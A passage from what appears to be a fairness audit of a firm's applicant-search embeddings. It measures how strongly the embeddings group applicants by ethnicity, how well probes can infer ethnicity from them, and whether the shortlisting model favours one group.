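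For each labelled applicant, the auditor takes the website's 20 results and keeps those with labels, about eight on average. The disagreement rate is 0.288 and the chance level is 0.32, so the corrected score is 0.10. None of 999 shuffles gives a rate that low, so the p-value is 0.001. The corrected score falls from 0.12 at k = 5 to 0.07 at k = 100. Group B makes up 28% of the labelled results for applicants in group B and 18% for applicants in group A.

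The auditor then trains probes on 6,000 of the labelled applicants and compares them on another 1,000. Logistic regression has a balanced accuracy of 65%, a random forest 70% and a neural network 75%. On the remaining 3,000, the network correctly classifies 76% of group A and 72% of group B, which gives a balanced accuracy of 74%, with a 95% interval of 72% to 76%. When trained on only 500 labels, the network has a balanced accuracy of 62%.

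On the same 3,000 people, the firm's model shortlists 480 of 2,400 applicants in group A (20%) and 102 of 600 in group B (17%). The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 6.4 percentage points.

| Question | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Does the search group people by ethnicity? | Yes, moderately. If applicants without labels are similar, a member of group B sees about 5.6 others from group B among 20 results, instead of 4. |
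| Could a partner infer ethnicity? | Yes, with errors. Of the 1,008 people whom the probe assigns to group B, 432 belong to it, or 43%, compared with 20% of all labelled applicants. |
| Could a partner's model discriminate? | Yes. A rule that accepts everyone whom the probe assigns to group A would accept 76% of group A and 28% of group B. The audit sets no upper limit on the gap. |
| Does the shortlisting model favour group A? | Unclear. The data are consistent with no gap and with a gap of six points. |

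The neighbour score alone would have understated the leak. Cover and Hart's formula would put the best possible balanced accuracy at no more than about 70%, but the probe reached 74%. The formula relies on neighbours being close, and 10,000 people are too few for that in 256 dimensions.

The firm could reasonably keep using the search while it looks into the grouping, but it has good reason not to share the embeddings as they are. The auditor needs more data to answer the shortlisting question. Measuring the gap to within one percentage point would take about 35,000 labelled applicants in the same proportions, which is more than the firm has in total.
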